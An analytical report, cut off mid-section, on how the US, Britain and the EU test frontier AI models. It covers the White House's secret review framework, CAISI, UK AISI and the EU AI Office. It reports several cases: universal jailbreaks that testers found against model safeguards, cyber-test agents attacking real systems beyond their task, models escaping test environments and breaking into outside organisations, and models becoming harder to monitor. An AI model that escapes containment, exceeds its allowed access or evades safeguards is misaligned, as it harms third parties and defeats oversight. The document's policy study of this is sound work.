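The White House declared the voluntary framework complete by its August 1 deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. White House staff went through it with companies on August 4. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants.

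Officials had no plan to publish the framework, according to three sources in Axios's *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order classifies the benchmarking process but neither requires nor forbids publishing the framework, which Axios expected to cover matters such as confidentiality, intellectual property and protection against insiders. Officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

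Keeping the framework private gives an advantage to the companies that have read it. A small developer outside the process cannot tell whether its next model might be covered, or how to find out. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The next day, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News) confirmed that the framework was still private.

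In mid-October, it was still unclear which models the American rules covered and whether they prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The second question matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute needs early access for its own tests. If the rules delay that access, they could also deprive CAISI of a useful second opinion.

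On September 29 the White House added another voluntary arrangement, an accord with leading AI companies that was behind Trump's call for self-policing. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) describes a non-binding document with four tiers, in which companies promise layered internal controls, regular stress tests and audits by independent evaluators. The executive order Trump signed the same day dealt with terminology, making "super intelligence" the government's preferred name for AI. The accord could produce more testing than the June order because its audits are not limited to hacking. But the companies engage the evaluators, and the accord gives the government no new way to check the evaluators' work.

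### Does "voluntary" describe the system?

OpenAI's experience in June suggests that government pressure can work without a legal order. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but when it announced the model on June 26, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, it released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the limit came "at the request of the US government" and called it bad news. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Hale (2026) reported on June 24, in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, that the White House was also pressing Meta to submit its models. Meta was among the participants by August.

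Critics in both political camps call this licensing. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, says the framework is "voluntary" in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-of-center Foundation for American Innovation, largely agrees. It treats the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirming its author's prediction, made when Trump signed the order, that the order would work as an involuntary system of prior approval.

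The Center for American Progress also argues that the Anthropic letter flatly contradicted the order's clause against licensing. That goes too far legally, because the clause restricts what officials may do under one section of the order, and the Commerce Department relied on export control law. An analysis in Just Security had pointed out that the administration could not lawfully impose a permit system without a statute. Export controls gave the department a statute to cite, though a court might have found that it did not cover this use.

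Defenders of the order also argue that no company has a legal duty to submit a model for review. They add that the framework did not yet exist in June, so the Anthropic case cannot show how it works now that companies have agreed procedures. The second argument has some force, because a lack of procedures probably made the June dispute worse. But Sacks, who was defending the government, said that Anthropic had refused a request before the government sent it an order. By his account, the government compelled a company that had refused a request, within days of the president ruling out mandatory licensing. Any company that receives a similar request will remember that, whatever the framework contains.

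Politics may also have played a part. The Defense Department was already fighting Anthropic in court over the department's attempt to declare the company a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. The limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that retaliation was not the whole explanation, since OpenAI had a Defense Department contract and still had to wait. Political misuse remains a risk, however. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives one party's national committee early access to a powerful model and denies it to the other. The order's text would not prevent this, and outsiders might never learn of it.

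Joining the review is therefore voluntary, but the word is misleading when applied to releasing a powerful model over the government's objection. Nor is the system quite licensing, under which a company ordinarily knows that it needs permission, what standard it must meet and how to challenge a refusal. Here, release is lawful unless officials step in, and companies cannot know in advance what would make them do so. The law firm HSF Kramer comes closer in *License to model* (2026), describing a voluntary framework backed by the threat of immediate export controls. This arrangement may be harder on developers than a license with published conditions. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called it "opaque, almost vibes-based" in remarks to Politico that PYMNTS relayed.

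A better test will come when a company declines a request under the finished framework and releases its model anyway. If the government accepts that, the critics will have overstated their case.

### The administration's case and the main criticisms

The administration's best argument is speed. It completed a framework within two months of signing an order, without waiting for Congress, while models' hacking abilities were improving quickly. GPT-5.6 went from limited preview to clearance in twelve days. A statute might have taken years and could have set a threshold that was out of date by the time it passed. The administration also wants to avoid burdening the industry. The order opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that in September the vice president praised working with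 AI companies instead of regulating them. If the threshold is high, most developers should never face the review.

The government has good reason to keep the tests themselves secret. A published list of tasks would show adversaries which abilities worry the NSA and perhaps which kinds of flaw it knows about. Developers could also train their models on the tasks, or train them to score just under the threshold. The government has much less reason to keep the framework's procedures secret. It could tell developers how to submit a model, how long a decision takes, who may ask for a delay and how it chooses trusted partners without revealing any test questions.

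The review's narrow focus on cyber is a more serious weakness. It would miss a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking, or one whose main danger was that its developer could not control it. Cyber is a sensible place to start, and CAISI can still test for biological and chemical risks under its agreements, but it is a small office with no power over release. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a wider move from AI safety to AI security. It warns that coverage could have gaps if developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

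The order provides no new money, which limits what it can do even in cybersecurity. The Congressional Research Service finds it unclear what resources the benchmarking will get or which organizations should do the technical work. An outside laboratory such as an FFRDC might help fill that gap. The NSA starts with far more staff and secure computing than CAISI, but model reviews would still need the same specialists as its other work.

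Critics also object to giving one official so much control over the threshold. The NSA director is a reasonable choice to judge hacking ability, since few others in government know as much about what a skilled attacker can do, and one person can decide faster than a committee. But the NSA breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones, so it has its own interest in early access to a model that finds unknown flaws. The director must consult other officials, but they have no veto, and the order creates no right that a company could enforce in court. The weakness of these checks matters a good deal if a designated model's developer can expect a request to hold back its release.

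Some proposed remedies would let the classified tests continue. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department, once it has identified the technical features that concern it, could publish an export control under 0Y521, a holding category for new technologies, so that all developers would know the threshold. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) called for verifiable evidence to replace trust in institutions. Rozenshtein thinks Congress must set the standards and the process if the federal government intends to control whether models are available. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model that third-party assessment finds unacceptably dangerous, with protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

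## What do the British and European bodies show?

Britain hired testers without giving them power over AI companies, while the European Union wrote powers into law before recruiting people to use them. Britain got results sooner. Its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published its first test results 13 months after ministers announced the task force it grew out of, and companies have since repaired safeguards because of its work. But its access to unreleased models depends on the goodwill of the companies and, as it discovered in September 2026, of the White House. The EU's AI Office can demand documents, test models and fine companies, but it has mostly asked questions in its first four months with those powers.

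### How Britain built a laboratory

The British government announced its Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million of initial funding (about $125 million, by FAS's conversion). Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair that June and reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. In November, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned the task force into the AI Safety Institute, and leading developers agreed to work with governments on testing models before release. None of this needed an act of Parliament. The government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

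The institute's first published results, in May 2024, covered five unnamed models. Testers got past the safeguards of all five with basic jailbreaks, prompts that make a model answer requests it should refuse. Politico had reported in April, five months after the summit, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet let the institute test a model before release. That November, the institute and its American counterpart published a joint evaluation of a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release.

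UK AISI early on described itself as a start-up in government with over 30 technical staff. By July 2026 it had more than 100, had tested over 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers, according to the annual report of its parent science ministry (DSIT 2026). Comparisons with CAISI's $10 million imply that its budget is roughly $80 million to $100 million a year.

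The institute pays less than AI companies do. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000, made up of an ordinary civil service salary and a technical allowance. The top of that range was close to the American federal ceiling of $195,200, so higher pay cannot explain why Britain recruited more specialists than CAISI. The institute could offer specialists priority access to new models, plenty of computing power and a chance to influence ministers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count bringing technical talent into government among its main achievements.

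AISI also has unusually direct access to the top of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency (UK AISI). AISI promises "direct lines to No. 10" in an August 2026 job advert, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. An alarming test result should therefore reach the prime minister quickly. The prime minister could then press the model's developer to act, but has no specific legal power to make the developer share the model with the institute.

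### What the institute has found

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarised two years of tests. On apprentice-level cyber tasks, models' average success rate rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in 2025. The length of tasks that models could complete unaided, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months. Models have since moved well past those levels. The trend was still worth publishing because it is hard to see from company announcements, since companies choose their own tests and change them between releases.

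A second set of tests measured safeguards by the work needed to defeat them. Expert attackers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a range of harmful requests. Finding one for biological misuse took them about 10 minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. They eventually found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. Measuring the work required is more informative than a pass or fail because it shows that safeguards can slow attackers down a great deal without stopping them.

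The report also estimated that open-weight models generally trail closed ones by about four to eight months. CAISI's later estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro falls at the top of that range. The lag limits what a staged release can achieve. If hacking ability follows the general pattern, defenders who get a dangerous model early have perhaps half a year to fix their systems before anyone can download something similar.

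In July 2026 the institute warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's cyber risk, because a model may succeed with a larger computing budget where it failed before. "The most informative evaluations may be expensive," it wrote, as quoted in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). If a small office can't afford long test runs, its results will tend to reassure officials more than they should.

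Testing can itself cause harm. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. The testers had given the agents internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools, and in a few runs the agents used it against real systems. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring runs as they happened and reconsidered how it designs evaluations. It resumed most of the work around the start of October. Even a well-funded government laboratory with strong links to the intelligence services lost control of a test, so a new office should budget for containment from the beginning.

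### Whether companies changed anything

Testing by UK AISI has led companies to change their safeguards. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given UK AISI and CAISI early versions of the filters that guard its models against misuse. The testers found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that the filters missed them. Anthropic said it then restructured the safeguards to deal with that whole class of attack. OpenAI said the same month that UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of these reports led to engineering fixes.

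These are the companies' own accounts, and both companies benefit from appearing cooperative. But the accounts are specific and fit with the dozens of vulnerabilities that Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding before release. They also show the value of close access, since outsiders who could only use the finished products would have had more trouble working out which layer of protection had failed.

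A company would probably want to make all of these repairs anyway. Fixing a filter costs less than delaying a product, and the company benefits from learning of a hole in its safeguards before criminals do. There seems to be no public case of a developer postponing or abandoning a release because of a British result. Britain's record therefore shows that expert testers can improve safeguards without legal powers, but it does not show what happens when a finding would cost the company a lot of money.

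### What happens when access stops

On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. Officials wanted to make sure US systems were secure first, according to Reuters (*White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the British institute (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026).

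*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that the administration dropped the request in October. The institute had gone 17 days without assured access, more than half the length of a 30-day test. A company that released a model during that time would have released it without a British check.

When a company refuses to share a model before release, UK AISI can test whatever the company later makes public, and it can tell ministers that nobody in the British government has examined the model. It can't fine the company, delay the release or order the company to hand over the model.

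Changing this would take legislation. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but more than two years after the party won the election, the institute still relied on companies' goodwill. Building expertise first risks this kind of delay, because once a voluntary arrangement works tolerably well, ministers have less reason to spend parliamentary time on a law, and companies have a reason to argue against one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute depend less on pre-release access and put more effort into supporting private British testing firms and researching neglected problems, such as tracing what AI agents do.

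### The powers the EU wrote into law

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks. It places heavier duties on developers of models that pose a "systemic risk", and it presumes such a risk when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could enforce them only from August 2, 2026 (Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026)).

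The Commission acts through its AI Office. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the powers by article:

- **Information (Article 91).** The office can demand technical documents and answers to questions.
- **Evaluation (Article 92).** It can test a model itself and require access to it, including to source code, if the documents are not enough or it suspects a systemic risk. It can also appoint outside experts to do the testing.
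- **Correction (Article 93).** It can require a developer to comply or to reduce a risk, and in serious cases to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- **Fines (Article 101).** It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The percentage sets the maximum fine for large developers. A company with €20 billion in sales could be fined up to €600 million, and the €15 million figure is the ceiling only for companies with sales under €500 million.

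The 2026 amendment to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, did not delay these powers. The changes the Commission announced postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and ban systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

Hiring lagged behind the new powers. Days before the powers began, the unit responsible for using them had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is about a third as many people as UK AISI has on its technical staff, and the European unit has to check companies' paperwork as well as test models. The office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Its power to hire outside experts could make up some of the shortfall, but the office still needs staff who can choose the right tests and notice when a contractor's result is wrong.

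### Four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers began. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, describes a clear change from the cooperative tone of the previous year. Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their heavier duties. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests but dates them September 1, so the number is less certain than the fact that requests were sent.

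By then the office had a harder case. In July, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment through an unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A recent Anthropic model had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from "a corporate blog post". Formal duties were meant to bring such news to the Commission directly, but it found out when the public did.

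In response, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on September 11 that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026), but its actions were more cautious. The AI Office first reviewed documents that the two companies had volunteered, judged them insufficient, and sent formal requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Euronews made the dispute public in mid-October in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

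In November the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It was still assessing the replies in early December (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal proceedings could begin that month, though the decision might slip into January (Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). That would be about five months after the first incident.

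The Commission also has a legal problem, because experts disagree about how far its powers reach when a model causes harm during testing (Soares 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A company could argue that this exemption covers an accident in its own laboratory. The Commission could reply that a developer's duty to manage systemic risk covers the whole life of a model it sells in Europe, including testing. The answer may depend on whether the versions involved were on sale in the EU, and Cornelißen notes that the Commission would not comment on which versions were.

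The office does not seem to have used its power to evaluate a model yet. In November a group of campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament warned EU leaders that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The group asked for the capacity to check claims, such as those about computing use and test results. They are right about this weakness, because an office that asks a company how it has improved its containment will receive a polished answer and will need testers to find out whether it is true.

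### Expertise first against powers first

| | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Task force announced in April 2023 | AI Act in force from August 2024 |
| First result | Tests of five models, May 2024 | Formal information requests, August 2026 |
| Time taken | 13 months | Almost 25 months |
| Access | Unreleased models, some without safeguards, if the company agrees | A legal right to documents and models; no known test under it |
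| Public output | Test results, a trends report, free testing software and an account of its own accident | Requests, warnings and guidance |
| Effect on developers | Repairs to safeguards before and after release | Written answers, and a threat of fines |

The comparison is unfair to the AI Office in one respect. UK AISI has been working for three years, while the AI Office has had its enforcement powers for four months, starting on a date set by law. The first results are also different kinds of work, since sending a letter is much easier than testing a model. However, nothing in the Act would have prevented the AI Office from asking for consent to test models in 2024.

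The EU had some influence before it could enforce anything. In 2025 it published a code of practice that tells developers how to meet their duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories promise to document how they manage severe risks and to send the AI Office reports on their models. UK AISI has no comparable claim to companies' documents. Documents are a poor substitute for tests, though, particularly when the agency reading them has too few specialists to question their contents.

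Britain's testing software may have the widest effect of anything in the table. UK AISI gives away Inspect, its framework for running evaluations, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. Legal powers would not have produced this shared software, which makes it easier for one laboratory to repeat another's test.

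On balance, the evidence favours hiring skilled testers before adding legal powers, because testers can get useful results without those powers and are needed to judge the answers that powers obtain. But the evidence also supports adding the powers later. Britain went 17 days without assured access three years after founding its institute, when its expertise was at its greatest, and it had no way to insist on access.

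### What carries over to the United States

Britain and the United States both founded their institutes in November 2023, with similar missions. Three years later the American one has far less money, and much of the difference comes from how each country approves spending. A British prime minister normally commands a majority in the House of Commons, so ministers can promise £100 million and expect Parliament to approve it. A president has to persuade Congress first, so American reformers can't count on moving as quickly as Britain, even with strong White House support.

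American policymakers can copy how Britain used its funding. Britain paid technical staff an allowance on top of standard salaries, brought senior researchers from companies and universities into the leadership of its testing body, and began testing before settling every question about the body's mandate. Some of this would need special hiring authority from Congress, but none of it requires a power to compel companies.

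Congress could easily reproduce the European imbalance. Because one set of committees writes an agency's powers and another decides its budget, Congress could give a testing body the right to demand models without funding staff to test them. A president acting alone could reproduce the British imbalance, with capable staff who depend on agreements that a company may end. Europe's one-year gap between imposing duties and enforcing them is worth copying to allow time for recruitment, provided that the recruitment money arrives at the start of the year.

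The Commission's role as investigator, judge and issuer of fines would be harder to copy in the United States. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that defendants are entitled to a jury trial when the financial markets regulator seeks civil penalties for fraud. A body that fined AI companies through its own hearings would probably face a similar challenge. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. An American statute would therefore need to state whether it covers accidents during internal testing, a point the AI Act leaves open to argument.

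Geography helps the United States because the companies that build most frontier models are American, and their offices, staff and much of their computing are within reach of American law. Britain lost access at another government's request, and the EU could face the same conflict if the US government told a company to withhold a model that the EU had demanded. CAISI is much less exposed to foreign pressure. Its access is more likely to be limited by a company's refusal or a decision elsewhere in the US government. A clear legal right to test would protect CAISI more reliably against a company's refusal than against a decision by its own government.

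## Which body should do the testing?

Supporters of the six competing designs disagree less about which tests to run than about who should run them, see the results and decide what happens next. An enlarged CAISI has the broadest support, partly because the office already has working test methods and agreements with developers. Its main weakness is that the politicians above it can silence it. Most of the alternatives offer something CAISI lacks, such as classified knowledge, legal authority or a larger workforce. Supporters of the sixth design doubt that the government needs a large testing body.

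Governments can also combine these designs. In October 2026 the data company Scale, through a partnership with CAISI, published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge models' risks in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

### An enlarged CAISI

In its memo on a "CAISI+", FAS proposed keeping the office in the Commerce Department and giving it three functions. It would test models for dangerous abilities and for deceptive or power-seeking behaviour. It would warn the president and the National Security Council in an emergency, through the channels the government uses for terrorism. It would carry out and fund research on keeping AI systems reliable and under control.

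FAS planned the expansion in stages. In the first six months, the office would borrow classified computing from the Energy Department's laboratories and agree with developers on how to get access to a model in a crisis. Over the next year, it would gain special hiring powers, start building a highly secure computing facility and recruit 80 to 150 technical staff. It would reach full capacity after about 18 months. FAS was aiming for early 2027, but CAISI still has its old budget. An expansion that began in January 2027 would reach full capacity in mid-2028 at the earliest.

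In its August 2026 report, IFP says it wants CAISI to be the government's hub for AI expertise, and that it thinks the office's autonomy matters more than its size. Other agencies would use CAISI's findings in their own fields: the CDC for biological risks, the NSA and CISA for cyber, and the Treasury for finance. The NSA would have a narrower role than it has now. It would help companies protect themselves, track AI-driven attackers across the industry, and tell CAISI how much AI speeds up the NSA's own codebreaking.

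IFP would also place CAISI staff inside the companies, where they could learn about major research projects, internal uses of new models and attitudes to risk. This is the most valuable part of the proposal because it would cover the internal use that pre-release tests miss. But CAISI would need the companies' permission.

The design also has support on the right. Mahmood, writing for the America First Policy Institute, wants CAISI to act as a "technical strike team" that lends its experts to other agencies, and to send national security leaders a quarterly report on AI competition with rival countries. ABC News reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A House committee voted unanimously to authorize the office.

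None of this would free CAISI from political control. Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI around April 2026, according to a report by The Information that Reuters relayed. Officials later told the office to pause its public reports on model reviews. A bigger budget would not have prevented either step. Supporters reply that a statute and a direct line to senior officials would give the director more standing. A statute would make the office harder to abolish, but senior officials could use the direct line to instruct the director as easily as the director could use it to warn them.

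Another, less discussed problem is that CAISI's supporters want it to help companies as well as judge them. Mahmood describes a "front door" where companies could ask for deregulation or for help against foreign rivals that copy their models. IFP would let CAISI contract with companies to support their safety work, for instance by subsidising computing. Officials who have spent a year solving a company's problems may hesitate to report that its new model is dangerous. CAISI could reduce this risk by rotating staff and separating testers from colleagues who assist companies.

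IFP also wants CAISI to inform export controls on AI products. The Commerce Department used those controls against Anthropic in June, so as long as access is voluntary, a company might refuse to share a model for fear that the test would supply evidence for an order against it.

### The NSA or the national laboratories

Supporters of a security-led design point out that the most worrying AI abilities involve weapons, and that people without clearances often cannot judge them. A tester checking whether a model reveals nuclear secrets must know those secrets. The NSA already leads the cyber tests under Executive Order 14409, and President Trump has since moved more of AI policy toward the intelligence agencies. In October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whose members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter,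 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

The Energy Department's laboratories are the main alternative to the NSA. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to create an AI evaluation program in that department. The laboratories' staff know more about nuclear weapons than anyone else, and unlike the NSA, the laboratories are civilian institutions that do not break into foreign computers.

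The security agencies may have less suitable computing than people assume. Mahmood writes that in 2025 the military's Central Command bought 28 advanced AI chips for classified work. Its chief data officer said he knew of nobody else in the Defense Department with that much on classified networks, though he may not have been counting the NSA's own machines. FAS considers a cluster of 128 chips the minimum for evaluating frontier models. The Energy Department is better placed, with a data center planned for 2026 that would have computing power equal to about 100,000 such chips, though its size would not guarantee its security.

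Mingyan Liu, in an October memo for the Federation of American Scientists, objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch its mistakes. The secrecy covers the rules as well as the tests. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued over the testing framework in early September (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government released 132 pages by mid-September, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought they revealed the framework only "very partly".

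Defenders can answer that Congress's intelligence committees may examine classified work on the public's behalf. Those committees can look for favoritism, but they can't rerun a benchmark to check the NSA's results.

Classification also makes findings harder to use. Most staff at AI developers are foreign nationals, according to Mahmood, and few of them could get an American security clearance, so the engineers best able to fix a flaw might be unable to read the report describing it. Britain's institute got companies to fix their safeguards by sending them detailed technical reports. An intelligence agency would have to remove classified information from such reports before sending them.

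### A new office or regulator

A new body could have its own statute, its own leader and a clear duty to the public. CAISI, by contrast, sits inside a standards agency within a department that promotes American business. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed one such new body, the Office of AI Security.

The case for a new regulator is stronger for frontier models than for most other AI. In its *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (2023), the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, argued that the government should regulate AI by sector and by outcome. Existing regulators could identify the high-consequence uses in their own fields and write rules for them. That works for software that approves loans or reads medical scans. A frontier model can write malware, explain chemistry and give medical advice, so no single existing regulator is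 responsible for it. Mahmood, who does not propose a new regulator, agrees that AI fits badly into most agencies' missions.

Creating a new office would take time. Congress would have to pass a law, and the office would then have to find premises, hire a leader and negotiate access that CAISI already has. The EU's AI Office did not start from nothing, yet it took almost 25 months from the start of the AI Act to make its first formal requests for information.

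IFP instead warns policymakers against creating any regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. Large developers can afford the lawyers that a licensing system requires, and may end up shaping the rules. Supporters can fairly answer the general fear of misuse by pointing out that officials can already misuse the powers they have. In June 2026 the government made Anthropic withdraw two models, even though there was no AI regulator or published standard. A statute that specifies when officials may block a model could leave them less room for favoritism than they have today.

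Congress may not be able to give a new regulator the independence that its supporters want. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions will erode neutral technical oversight by independent agencies. One of those decisions, *Slaughter*, concerned the president's power to dismiss a member of an independent commission. If a president can remove the new regulator's head over an unwelcome finding, the regulator would lose much of its advantage over CAISI. It would still have legal powers, but Congress could give those to CAISI too.

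### FFRDCs as assessors

A federally funded research and development center, or FFRDC, is a privately run laboratory that works for a government sponsor. Liu proposes that the Defense Department designate several to assess frontier models. A center would run the tests and report its results to federal officials with clearances, who would still decide whether a model counts as a covered frontier model.

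Liu compares this to FedRAMP, a program in which outside assessors check a cloud service's security and federal officials authorize it for government use. The comparison is loose, because cloud companies usually hire and pay their own FedRAMP assessors. FFRDCs would be more independent. Their agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from the developers whose models they would test.

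The centers Liu names include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and a national security center run by MITRE, a nonprofit company. They already have secure premises, defense contracts and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their staff are not subject to federal salary ceilings in the way CAISI's staff are.

An extra body between the developer and the deciding agency takes time, and the government has at most 30 days before trusted partners get a covered model. Liu accepts that the step would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the contracts, staff and facilities already exist. That is probably right if the centers prepare their tasks in advance. But getting the best performance from a new AI model takes different skills from cybersecurity, and the centers would compete with other employers for people who have them.

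The centers would also be less independent of the government than of developers. A laboratory that gets most of its income from the Defense Department might be slow to contradict the department or the NSA. It would help if the laboratory published its methods and a second center repeated some of its tests. Liu separately proposes that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, which would make the selection more transparent without revealing any test.

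There seems to be no public example of an FFRDC doing this job for frontier models under the June order. CAISI could try a small version first. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which Mahmood wants agencies to use more, lets CAISI borrow specialists from the centers and share the cost of their salaries.

### Private evaluators under public supervision

Government could set the standard and leave the testing to private organisations. The best-developed version comes from Fathom, a nonprofit group that promotes "independent verification organizations". Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped develop the idea, explains it in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). She supports the Great American AI Act, a bill from Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, which would apply it to the most powerful models as follows:

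1. CAISI sets the acceptable level of risk, together with the White House science office, security agencies and outside experts.
2. Licensed private verifiers test the models and monitor them continuously.
3. The verifiers report to CAISI at least twice a year.
4. When a verifier concludes that a model is too dangerous for the market, state and federal attorneys general may seek a court order against its deployment.

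Hadfield calls this a crash test of the product rather than an audit of whether the company kept its word. She responds to the suggestion that Congress should simply fund CAISI by saying that adequate tests do not exist yet. Testers can learn a lot by attacking a model, but they cannot say when they have tested enough to call it safe. She expects a market for verification to draw money and talent into inventing better tests.

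A market would probably produce more tests, but they might not be stricter. If developers choose and pay their verifiers, a verifier that finds few problems will win more business. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warned that companies may avoid auditors who are truly independent and rigorous. Its comment is cited in *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem*, from NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. A minimum standard set by CAISI would limit the damage, but the quality of an evaluation depends largely on how hard the tester tries, which is difficult to specify in a license.

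The clearinghouse proposed by the Federation of American Scientists is designed to remove auditors' incentive to go easy on the developers they audit. Developers that opt in would pay fees to the clearinghouse, which would accredit auditors and assign one to each job. An auditor could then be strict without losing its next contract. Public companies, by contrast, choose their own financial auditors, although the proposal takes that system as one of its models. The proposal's weakness is that participation is voluntary, and the developers with the most to hide have the most reason to stay out. Congress could make participation compulsory, or the government could buy models only from companies that take part.

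Whichever body does the testing would also need better access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that would work even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. It finds that even the best current assessments lack features that are standard in older industries, such as extensive use of confidential information. A former OpenAI policy chief founded an institute in January 2026 to press for such audits. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) notes that the EU's code of practice already calls for developers of models with systemic risk to give external evaluators free access.

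The sector would take time to grow. Alan Davidson, who ran the telecommunications agency, said in March 2024 that a well-functioning audit system could take years to build and would need a new workforce of auditors (CPA Practice Advisor's *U.S. Agency Calls for Audits of AI Systems to Hold Companies Accountable* (2024)). More than two years later, Hadfield still says the strongest independent work comes from a few small organisations that rely on whatever access they can negotiate.

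### METR inside OpenAI and Anthropic

METR is one of those small organisations, and its 2026 assessments are the best evidence of what private testers can do without legal powers.

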